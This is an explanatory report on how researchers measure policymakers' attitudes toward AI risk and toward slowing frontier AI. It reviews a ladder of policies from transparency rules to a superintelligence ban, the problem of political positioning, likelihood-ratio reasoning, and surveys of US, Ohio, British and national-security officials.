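# How policymakers' attitudes toward AI risk and slowing AI are measured

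## What does it mean to measure an official's attitude to slowing AI?

Governments can influence how fast companies build more powerful AI systems, so researchers, campaigners and journalists try to find out what policymakers think about it. Policymakers, or officials, are elected legislators, their staff, appointed officials and career civil servants. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of the people who build these models think they could end human life. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the company Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). One possible response is restraint, which means deliberately slowing, pausing, capping or prohibiting the development of frontier AI. Rules on how people use AI are separate, and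 an official can want many of them without wanting to slow AI development.

Researchers cannot observe an official's attitude directly. They have to infer it from questionnaire answers, speeches, signatures and votes, and the official usually had some audience in mind. A sincere belief is what an official thinks is true or desirable, whatever the audience. Positioning is saying or doing something because of its effect on voters, party, donors or colleagues. An official can do both at once, by expressing a sincere belief for its effect, and this is a large part of why attitudes are difficult to measure.

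### Belief, preference, priority and public position

The word "attitude" covers four things that can vary separately in the same person.

An official's beliefs about risk, for example that AI could escape human control, differ from their beliefs about how powerful AI will become. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". About a week earlier, he had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Someone who expects AI to become very powerful may see that as a reason to hurry to build it.

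An official also has preferences about policy, and these depend on more than the size of the risk. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, two months after prominent researchers and executives had asked for a six-month pause, Senator Cory Booker said "There will be no pause". His reason, according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*, was that no body existed to enforce one. That is a forecast about feasibility, and it does not show how dangerous he thought AI was or whether he would have voted for an enforceable pause. Representative Maxwell Frost expressed both worry and a similar doubt in remarks published on the website of the Office of Rep. Dave Min. He had no faith in Congress to set guardrails, and he pictured the house on fire in ten years.

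An official's attitude also includes priority, meaning how high the official ranks an issue when time is short. In September 2026, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had cancelled a committee drafting session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. A legislator can favor a bill but put others ahead of it, and the delay may affect what happens to the bill more than the legislator's support does.

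The public position is whatever the official has said or done on the record. It is the easiest of the four to collect, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for the other three.

A careful study asks about these separately. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. They asked what effects the officials expected from AI, then whether the government should regulate it, and then whether each of a list of policies would benefit the country. An official could therefore report expecting harm from AI but oppose regulating it. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a project that used language models to collect and score the public statements of members of Congress, gave separate scores for how seriously a member takes artificial general intelligence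 (AI that can match people across most mental tasks), how much the member worries about a threat to humanity, and how far competition with China drives the member's views. All three scores describe public positions. A reader who had recently started working in policy commented on the project that a politician can voice concern about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

### A ladder of policies

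"Do you support regulating AI?" is a poor question for measuring whether an official wants to slow AI, because officials with very different views on that could all answer yes. The proposals before American legislators range from rules that would not change the pace of development to rules that would stop it.

1. Transparency rules make developers disclose risks, submit to audits or report incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, concerns this territory. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a clause that would bar new state obligations on developers in exactly those three areas.
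2. Testing rules have somebody other than the developer examine a model, in stronger versions before its release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, which Solender reports they pressed leaders to bring to a vote.
3. A power to block lets the government stop the release of a model it judges unsafe. Senate negotiators were drafting this in September 2026, with a right for the company to challenge the decision in federal court, as Stan relates. By the end of that month the chamber's bipartisan talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
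4. Licensing reverses the default, so that a developer needs permission first. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body in a September 2023 framework, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has summarized.
5. A pause stops development of the most advanced systems for a time, or until some condition holds.
6. A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, prohibits one kind of system permanently.

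In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combined the two most restrictive positions in one bill. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Support for a milder measure does not show support for a stricter one. A company can meet every transparency rule and still build as fast as before, so an official who wants AI built as fast as possible can vote for transparency. Some officials may back testing because they expect the models to pass. Others may back a mild bill to reduce pressure for a severe one. Others may think that testing works but that a pause would let China take the lead.

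Support for a strong measure doesn't reliably imply support for a weaker one either, because people who want a ban sometimes reject transparency rules as inadequate. When Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft in June 2026, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A legislator who voted no for that reason would look like an opponent of regulation in a tally of votes. Some proposals also have no clear place on a scale from transparency rules to a ban. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require AI systems to have a human-activated "kill switch", a design requirement that need not slow development.

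Definitions of superintelligence also vary. News reports described the Sanders–Casar ban as covering AI that exceeds human cognition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' own summary, sets a much lower bar by including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. An official who tells a reporter that she supports banning superintelligence may have the higher bar in mind. A survey question or scoring rule therefore has to state the rung, and preferably the definition as well.

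### A pause on AI and a state-law moratorium

The word "moratorium" has misled more than one reader of the record because people use it for at least three proposals, including a pause on AI development and a halt to building data centers. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would halt data center construction until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. Such a halt would slow AI indirectly by limiting computing power, but a legislator can also support it out of concern for local electricity bills.

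The third is a state-law moratorium, a proposed federal ban on states regulating AI. It is close to the opposite of a pause, since it removes rules on developers. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating such language again in November 2025. Over the following year, the main attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. Broadband Breakfast notes that none of these is a statute.

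An official can oppose a moratorium on state AI laws without supporting restraint. A senator may vote against one to protect her state's authority or its child-safety laws, with no view about superintelligence. An official can also support overriding state laws without wanting AI left unregulated. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models would also override state AI laws, and Trahan has called for "floor preemption", under which federal law displaces weaker state laws and leaves stronger ones in place.

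### Why officials take positions

The standard account of political posturing is in the political scientist David Mayhew's 1974 book *Congress*. Mayhew assumes that members of Congress must constantly do things that help them win re-election, and he sorts these into three activities. Advertising is spreading the member's name with little or no issue content. Credit claiming is persuading people that the member personally caused something good, such as a dam in the district. Position taking is publicly stating a judgment on anything likely to interest political actors, which can be done by voting.

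Members of Congress have difficulty claiming credit on large national questions. With 535 members, hardly anyone believes one who takes responsibility for curbing inflation, and the same would be true of controlling AI. But any member can take a position. Mayhew calls the position taker "a speaker rather than a doer" because voters reward the pleasing statement whether or not anything comes of it. He lists floor speeches, newsletters, petitions and "even interviews with political scientists" among the places where members register positions, so members can take positions for researchers as they do for other audiences.

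Mayhew also describes how members of Congress fit their positions to their audiences. They make strong declarations when their constituents agree and stay vague when their constituents are divided. On a controversial issue, a congressional office would normally prepare two form letters, one for constituents in favor and one for those against, that did not directly contradict each other. Members at risk of losing their seats have a reason to gamble on new issues, which shows their colleagues which issues are politically usable. An early champion of AI safety might be gambling in this way or might be unusually worried about AI, and could give the same speech in either case.

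In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. The warning drew 142 million views on X, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that it led many members of Congress to call for new regulation. Some of those members may have learned something new about the risk, while others may have been responding to their voters' interest in the warning. The timing of their calls fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether their own views had changed.

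Position taking can be sincere. Mayhew's account concerns what members gain from a statement, and a member can gain from saying what she believes. A position that hurts a member electorally doesn't prove sincerity either, because only the gain or loss she expected at the time bears on her motive. House Republicans who signed an early petition for Barry Goldwater lost more ground in 1964 than colleagues who had not, but the signers seem to have expected the association to help them. Carson and Bovitz (2006), in *Position-Taking and Electoral Accountability in the U.S. House of Representatives*, note how hard it is to find systematic evidence that positions change election results at all.

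### Why officials hide a concern

An official who says nothing about AI risk may still be worried about it. Mayhew thought the best strategy for most members of Congress, most of the time, was to keep their old positions and be slow to take new ones. Outside recorded votes, that caution can mean silence. In *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, Highton and Rocca (2005) studied which members took positions on abortion when no vote forced them to. Whether a member spoke depended in important ways on how divided and how extreme constituency opinion was, and on how well it matched the member's own preferences. If AI works in a similar way, an official's silence partly reflects opinion in the district.

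Officials also face pressure from their party. In September 2026, a Republican who publicly expressed fear of losing control of AI would have been at odds with a president who called the fear a hoax and a House speaker, Mike Johnson, who warned against smothering innovation. Officials also risk sounding foolish. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said AI executives express fear in private but soften their language in the press "to sound sensible." Officials have similar reasons to do the same, though his remark was about companies and isn't evidence that officials do.

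The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants under social pressure. Doing this convincingly often requires misstating what one knows as well. An official who conceals support for a pause may therefore also play down the risk, which makes his answers about both belief and policy unreliable. Hidden and feigned concern can't be assumed to cancel out in a total. The count of worried officials will probably be too low when alarm is unfashionable, and it may be too high after a week of alarming headlines.

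### How much one act should change an estimate

Both errors come from treating an act as if it had a fixed meaning. A better question is how much more often concerned officials perform the act than unconcerned ones do. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

P(act | concerned) / P(act | not concerned)

The ratio is the probability that an official who holds the concern performs the act, divided by the probability that an official without the concern performs it. Multiplying this ratio by the odds that the official is concerned, as estimated before considering the act, gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

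Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 officials are concerned about AI risk. If 60% of the concerned officials and 30% of the others give a speech about it, 120 concerned and 240 unconcerned officials give one. The probability that an official who gives a speech is concerned is therefore 33%, up from 20% for officials overall. Now suppose that 10% of the concerned officials and 1% of the others perform an act that requires them to give something up. That group contains 20 concerned and 8 unconcerned officials, so the probability is 71%. The act raises the probability more because concerned officials are ten times as likely as the others to perform it, but only twice as likely to give a speech.

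| Invented case | Concerned who act (of 200) | Unconcerned who act (of 800) | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the official acts | Estimate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 120 | 240 | 2 | 33% | 13% |
| Costly act | 20 | 8 | 10 | 71% | 19% |
| Speech during a public alarm | 160 | 480 | 1.3 | 25% | 11% |

Two out of three officials who give the speech are unconcerned, because there were so many more unconcerned officials to begin with. The last column shows that performing the costly act is good evidence of concern, but not performing it is almost no evidence of unconcern, since 180 of the 200 concerned officials never do it. The bottom row describes a month when everyone is talking about AI, so there are far more speeches and each one is weaker evidence.

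The ratios for several acts can be multiplied only if the acts are independent once we know whether the official is concerned. Three speeches from the same staff draft are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Researchers also need to define "concerned" before they estimate the probabilities. An act may distinguish officials who fear losing control of AI from those who do not, without distinguishing supporters of a pause from supporters of testing. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and evidence is needed to establish which acts have high ratios. Using the formula at least makes researchers consider how many unconcerned officials would have done the same.

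### The main methods

In an elite survey, researchers ask the same questions of many people who hold or have held positions of power or expertise, and the results depend heavily on who declines to answer. Some surveys conceal individual answers, for example through a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Interviews and private conversations let an official explain and qualify a view, but they cover few people, and the official may want to please the listener. In stance scoring, human readers or language models assign numbers or grades to speeches, hearing remarks and posts. Cosponsorship, the formal addition of a legislator's name to someone else's bill, and signatures on pledges show which proposals an official will back in writing. Roll-call votes, which record each legislator's choice by name, are hard to avoid, but a member's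 position can remain unclear if they vote one way on sending a bill back to committee and the other way on passing it.

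## What have surveys of elected officials found?

Surveys of elected officials have found broad support for regulating AI in both main American parties and a preference among British members of Parliament for putting safety before growth. The surveys contain almost nothing about slowing AI. Their questions were mostly about privacy, hiring, policing and jobs, and most of the questionnaires were written before Congress began to argue about superintelligence.

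### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues ran the most detailed of these surveys, on American local officials. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls state and local officials for researchers, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves, in November 2022. The two waves had different respondents, so they show how opinion moved in the group but not how many officials changed their minds.

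Hatz and colleagues describe their sample by the number of completed surveys, not the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate a response rate from that description. They do compare the respondents' areas with all areas of the same type, and the 2022 respondents came from places that were somewhat larger, better educated and more Democratic. For township officials, the median Democratic vote share in 2020 was 48% in the sample and 39% in the population. The comparison only covers places, though, and two officials from the same town can differ greatly in how much they care about AI.

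The main question was how strongly respondents agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government". Agreement rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. A change in the party mix can't explain the overall rise, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans than the first (59% against 55%). The faster rise among Republicans is less certain, because Hatz and colleagues found that the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant.

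The statement doesn't sit on any rung of the policy ladder, since it leaves the kind of regulation open.

The survey also asked respondents to rate whether specific policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. Each respondent saw five policies chosen at random from a list of 15, so each policy received roughly 340 answers across both waves. The table gives the seven policies with the clearest results. Its last column is the estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans, on a scale where "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" are four points apart.

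| Policy | Agree it would be beneficial | Democrats above Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Retraining for workers at risk from automation | 76% | 0.6 |
| Rules that deployed AI be safe, robust and fair | 72% | 0.6 |
| Stronger antitrust rules | 58% | 0.7 |
| Stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions | 55% | 0.8 |
| Bias audits of AI used in hiring | 52% | 0.8 |
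| Universal basic income | 24% | 1.7 |

Republicans were significantly less favorable than Democrats toward 13 of the 15 policies. The four widest gaps were on universal basic income, corporate taxes, wage subsidies and the social safety net, which the parties disagreed about long before AI. Some of the apparent partisan divide on AI policy is therefore an older disagreement about taxes and welfare.

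None of the 15 policies would slow the development of AI. The only proposed ban, on police use of facial recognition, was opposed by more officials than supported it. Subsidies for American makers of semiconductors and advanced AI hardware, and immigration reform for AI developers, would, if anything, speed development up. The item closest to the ladder is "regulation that ensures deployed AI systems are safe, robust, and fair". It might imply the testing rung, but it doesn't mention a tester, and it concerns systems already in use. The hiring audits belong with the transparency rules, but they cover only one narrow use.

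Most of the officials expected that between 2025 and 2050 AI would increase surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and the probability of war between great powers (56%). War was the closest item to a catastrophe among the 17 effects listed, which did not include human extinction or loss of control over AI. Republicans and Democrats differed significantly on only two effects, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were more pessimistic about both. Republican officials therefore expected about as much harm as Democratic officials but wanted less regulation, so beliefs about risk should not be inferred from support for policy.

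After ChatGPT's release, officials became much more negative about whether AI would have "an overall positive or negative effect on the US from now until 2100". In 2022, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one, compared with 22% and 55% in 2023. This shift is hard to interpret because, in the main analysis, officials' expectations did not change significantly for any of the 17 specific effects, and neither did their support for any of the 15 specific policies. An alternative analysis, which treated "don't know" answers as missing instead of neutral, did find changes in four effects: officials in 2023 expected a worse quality of life, a weaker economy, a weaker democracy and more misinformation than officials in 2022 had.

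Support for regulation in general rose by 18 points, while support for particular regulations stayed roughly the same. This may be partly due to sample size, since each policy drew only about 170 answers per wave and the survey could easily have missed a moderate shift. A year of headlines may also have changed officials' general mood more than their views on what to do. If so, a rise in support for "regulating AI" is little evidence that support for a pause has risen too.

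Local officials also have little to do with frontier AI. Most (57%) thought their government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel adequately informed to make them.

In an earlier survey, published in 2021 before generative AI was a political subject, Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 local officials about adopting AI for purposes such as driving and surgery. Hatz and colleagues, who knew of no other earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, report that approval varied widely with the use. Horowitz and Kahn were studying whether officials would accept AI tools, so their results don't show what officials thought about the pace of AI development.

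### State legislators, a year before ChatGPT

State legislators' views matter more because they can write rules for AI companies. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, January 2026) reports a survey of state legislators conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators as a follow-up to an earlier email experiment, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of 1.8% that the researchers describe as typical. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

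The questionnaire first defined AI as systems that do tasks usually requiring human intelligence. Its examples included blocking spam, diagnosing skin cancer and predicting what people will buy online. Respondents who based their idea of AI on these examples were thinking of tools quite unlike the models that worry people now.

Nearly all officials surveyed (96%) agreed that "AI should be carefully managed". Concerned and unconcerned officials agree with an item like this at almost the same rate, so it barely distinguishes between them (its likelihood ratio is near 1). A forced-choice question distinguished between officials somewhat better, with 73% choosing the view that AI's "social and ethical risks are a major concern" over the view that the risks would be easy enough to address. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) chose the first view at similar rates.

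Two other questions show how much depends on wording. One offered a choice between "It is too soon to regulate AI; we don't know enough about it yet" and the view that the risks of waiting are too large. Here 65% wanted to start regulating now, with no significant difference between the parties. The other question offered three arrangements:

- Private companies regulate their own behavior, with little government oversight.
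- Governments "monitor, oversee, and provide incentives, but not formally regulate AI".
- Governments step in to regulate AI formally.

Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Given the party mix of the sample, that is a little under half of all respondents. Most Republicans preferred the middle option, and 8% preferred self-regulation. The same respondents therefore agreed across party lines on one question but differed by 29 points on the other. The most likely explanation is that respondents interpreted "start regulating now" in their own ways, and that many Republicans had fairly light regulation in mind.

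Jacobson and colleagues also gave respondents a list of possible laws and asked them to tick any they would support or like to see introduced in their state. A privacy law was the most popular, at 64%. A law "requiring companies to perform risk assessments for certain AI products" came second, at 45%, with no significant difference between the parties. This law belongs on the lowest rung, since the company examines its own product. The 45% is probably an underestimate of support, because someone who leaves a box empty may have no objection to the law. Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own AI expertise, which most of the higher rungs would require.

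The questionnaire did let respondents favor some restraint on five applications: predictive policing, the automation of labor, autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and online recommendations. For each, they could answer "Risks outweigh benefits; development and use should be discouraged". This goes further than anything Hatz and colleagues asked because it includes development. But each answer covers only one application, and a legislator who wants to discourage autonomous weapons may want everything else built quickly. Discouraging development is also much weaker than pausing it.

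The researchers compared the survey with the history of four state laws, and the comparison suggests that agreement in a survey does not reliably predict agreement on a bill. Idaho's legislature voted unanimously to require openness about the software courts use to assess defendants before trial, but only after the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. In Colorado in 2021, a bill on discrimination in AI-assisted insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Legislators from both parties would probably have said in a survey that they worried about AI's ethical risks. They disagreed when a bill addressed a particular risk, especially racial discrimination, or placed new duties on business.

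One of the four laws, however, which paused the purchase of facial recognition tools by Colorado police and public schools in 2022, won more Republican support than the insurance bill had. Jacobson and colleagues think the witnesses may have helped, since six academics testified in support of the restrictions and none had testified on insurance. Their survey is consistent with this explanation. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as voices to listen to, but both parties on average ranked academics second on AI's ethical and social implications. The vote shows that Republican legislators don't reject every measure that includes a pause, though a pause on buying one kind of tool is very different from a pause on building frontier models.

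### Forty members of the Ohio legislature

The most recent poll of legislators, and the smallest, is the March 2026 edition of the Gongwer-Werth poll, an occasional anonymous survey of Ohio legislators. It included six questions about AI, and 40 legislators responded, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. That is about 30% of the legislature's 132 members.

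The clearest result concerned which level of government should regulate AI.

| | Federal | State | Undecided | No regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73% | 7% | 20% | – |
| Republicans | 28% | 40% | 24% | 8% |

These percentages exactly match a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans. If that was the sample, the 7% of Democrats who preferred state regulation are one person, and the 8% of Republicans who wanted no regulation are two. The gap between the parties on federal regulation is still large enough to take seriously as a description of the members who replied, but the smaller figures aren't worth interpreting.

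The question can't be placed on the ladder because it is about who should regulate AI, not how strictly. It is more relevant to the dispute over a moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans in Washington have led the attempts to override those laws, while the largest group of Ohio Republicans in the poll wanted states to regulate AI. But state legislators have an obvious interest in keeping their own powers, and members could prefer state control whether they want strict rules or hardly any.

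The poll also found that 3% of respondents, which must be one member, thought using AI should be avoided. Another 38% were undecided on whether government should use AI more, and 39% were undecided on whether students should use it for schoolwork. The poll was taken more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and most respondents reported using AI in their own legislative work.

### British MPs on whether AI is moving too fast

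Only one of these surveys asked legislators directly about the pace of AI. YouGov questioned 108 members of the British House of Commons online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of AI policy and advocacy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) describes the sample as representative of the make-up of the Commons at the time. The sample included 17% of the 650 members, but the response rate would depend on how many MPs YouGov approached.

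Carter reports in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 45% of MPs thought AI was developing too fast and 22% disagreed. On the rollout of AI, 60% put safety first and 14% put innovation and growth first. The fieldwork began six weeks after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, so the idea of slowing AI development was in the news.

Believing that AI is developing too fast is different from supporting a policy to slow it. An MP who holds this belief may want a pause, but she may also want regulators to speed up, or may think that Britain can't influence the pace of American companies. MPs who don't think AI is developing too fast have little reason to want it slowed, so support for restraint among those surveyed was probably no higher than 45%, and could have been far lower. This ceiling is rough because some of the third who neither agreed nor disagreed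 might have accepted a pause as a precaution. Even a perfectly random sample of 108 of the 650 MPs would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

MPs' other answers don't suggest they were alarmed. More were optimistic about AI (44%) than pessimistic (27%), and only 23% said they understood its implications. Just 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, and the parties hardly differed (7% of Conservatives and 6% of Labour members), according to UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* suggests their discomfort was with everyday uses. Two-thirds were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI decisions on credit scores and insurance premiums.

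The sponsor's interests probably shaped the choice of subjects. One of Appraise's founders used the results to complain of "scaremongering" and warned that too much attention to long-term fears could obscure AI's current benefits and risks. A group worried about losing control of AI would have asked different questions.

The general election of July 2024 replaced that House of Commons, and no later published poll of MPs on slowing AI has been found. Pollsters can reach the new members, however. For *What Do British Politicians Think?*, Pearson and Jeffery had the company Survation question 103 of them in late 2024 on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate change. They warn that such a poll is less robust than an ordinary poll of the public and should be treated with care. They also emailed every local councillor in the United Kingdom, sent two reminders, and got 1,757 replies,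 a response rate of about 9%.

There also seems to be no published poll of members of the European Parliament on the question, although that parliament passed the most comprehensive AI law anywhere. Researchers have studied its documents instead. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German research center CAIS, reports that Goldmann and Plümer found that the parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely the same between 2020 and 2024, even after the release of ChatGPT. Documents and questionnaires measure different things, so this finding doesn't indicate that European legislators reacted less to ChatGPT than American local officials did.

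### Congressional staff

Members of Congress rarely answer surveys, so pollsters survey their staff, who draft bills and advise on votes. The staff's answers may differ from those the members would give.

A CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides, published in early 2026, asked who should regulate AI. Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% chose a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 37% wanted only federal regulation, 3% only state regulation and 3% regulation by presidential executive order. These figures add up to 100%, which leaves no visible share for aides who wanted no regulation or had no opinion. Like the Ohio question, this one concerns the division of power between Washington and the states. Aides who chose "combination"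 rejected exclusive federal control, but they could have held any view about the pace of AI.

The news outlet Punchbowl News regularly polls small groups of senior congressional staff in a survey called the Canvass. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) lists 85 respondents, 41 Democratic and 44 Republican, among them chiefs of staff and legislative directors. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports a spring 2026 poll that asked how likely various bills were to pass before the end of the current Congress. Only 11% of staff thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass, against 43% for protections for children online. Republicans (18%) were more likely than Democrats (5%) to expect a framework to pass. Because the question asked for a forecast, the low numbers reflect staff's views of Congress more than their views of AI. A staffer who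 badly wants a strict AI law can still think it has no chance.

The consultancy Penta Group ran a much larger survey, questioning 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Its reported results concern the use of AI, not attitudes toward AI risk or slowing AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that 27% of respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Surveying federal officials about AI on this scale is evidently possible.

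### How far up the ladder the questions go

| Respondents | Fieldwork | Answers | Coverage | Question closest to slowing AI | Highest rung reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US local officials | 2022 and 2023 | 524 and 504 | Unknown | Ban on police facial recognition | Transparency, perhaps testing |
| US state legislators' offices | 2021–22 | 129 | 1.8% of those invited | Discouraging development of AI for a given use | Transparency |
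| Ohio legislators | March 2026 | 40 | 30% of seats | Whether AI should be avoided | None |
| British MPs | May 2023 | 108 | 17% of seats | Whether AI is developing too fast | None |
| Congressional aides | Early 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Which level of government should regulate | None |

None of these questions is about licensing, a power to block unsafe models, a pause on AI or a ban on superintelligence. The answers therefore don't show what share of elected officials want restraint, and they barely narrow the range. Support for a pause among local officials in 2023 was presumably below the 74% who favored regulation, because an official who rejects government regulation of AI is unlikely to want the government to pause it.

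The surveys are better evidence on how the parties differ. In both of the larger American studies, Republicans and Democrats had similar worries but disagreed more when a question involved formal rules, public spending or a bigger government. Most ways of restraining AI would need a strong government agency to enforce them, so a question about a pause would probably divide the parties more than a question about risk does. This is a guess, because some Republicans may see a ban on superintelligence more as defending humanity against a few companies than as extending government.

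Many of the answers probably also reflected weak opinions. Half the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, fewer than a quarter of MPs thought they understood its implications, and more than a third of the Ohio members were undecided on simple questions about its use. Question wording and recent news have more influence on people with weak opinions.

The age of the data is a serious problem. As of December 2026, the newest answers from local officials are three and a half years old, and those from state legislators are almost five. Support for regulation rose by 18 points in the single year between the two waves of the local survey. Since then, senators have drafted a power to block unsafe models, two members of Congress have introduced a ban on superintelligence, and the president has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. A Republican who answered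 in 2022 had hardly any party line on AI to follow. Jacobson and colleagues believe that the room for bipartisan agreement has narrowed since their survey, as lobbying has become better organized and proposals more demanding. Concern about AI may also have grown among officials of both parties, and no published survey of them is recent and large enough to show which change was bigger.

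## How far can a survey be trusted when most of those invited do not answer?

In the spring and summer of 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 people with experience in national security how dangerous they thought AI was. The answers are far more recent than those from local officials and state legislators, and many of the respondents had held senior posts. But the institute had invited 350 people, so about two-thirds did not complete the survey. Response rates in surveys of officials are often much lower, so anyone who uses these surveys has to assume something about the people who didn't reply.

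### Who took part

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used a convenience sample, meaning respondents were chosen because they could be reached, not drawn at random from a defined population. The researchers invited people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). They received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and the institute offered $150 for completing it. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest used an online form. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order.

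Most respondents (87%) were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council staff. The published results don't separate serving officials from former ones, so they don't show how many respondents can still make policy. Only 17% of those with government experience, about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress.

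About 85% of respondents dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs, so their answers are better informed than those of the local officials but a weaker guide to what an ordinary official at the Pentagon or the State Department thinks.

### What they answered

The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75% and clustered toward the two ends of that range, so few answers were near the median. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Many respondents probably thought AI could escape human control without a disaster on that scale.

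These probabilities are rough. A separate question asked respondents for an early, a middle and a late year by which AI would match human abilities. Seventeen gave the years in an order that made no sense, and two more gave them in reverse. People who struggle to express a forecast this way may not be distinguishing carefully between 20% and 35%.

The Institute for Security and Technology's own staff misread the 33% figure, which is the median respondent's estimate of the probability that AI will escape human control. The institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that it would, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About half of them thought the chance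 was a third or less.

### The 61% who put the risk at or above their limit

The most quoted result compares how likely each respondent thought an AI-caused catastrophe was with the highest chance of catastrophe they thought society should tolerate for the sake of leading in AI. Respondents chose a range for each, such as 1% to under 5%. For the highest tolerable chance, 35% of respondents set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one.

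Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both. The published percentages match these counts:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |

The 61% is the sum of the first two rows. It's a fair summary if the reader knows that it represents 34 people and that "at" means only that both answers fell in the same range. Someone who put the risk at 1% and the limit at 4% would have chosen the same range for both, even though they thought the risk was well below the limit.

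Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are careful to write "at or above" in their main findings. But they head a chart in the appendix with the claim that most experts put the risk "above" their acceptable threshold, and they make a similar claim when discussing the key findings. That is wrong, because only 45% put the risk above their threshold. There is a majority only if the nine people in the middle row, who put the risk at their threshold, are included.

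A respondent whose estimate of the risk exceeds the limit she would accept has said something close to "we should not pursue AI leadership on these terms". She may still oppose a pause, for example because she thinks better testing would bring the risk under her limit.

### Speed against safety

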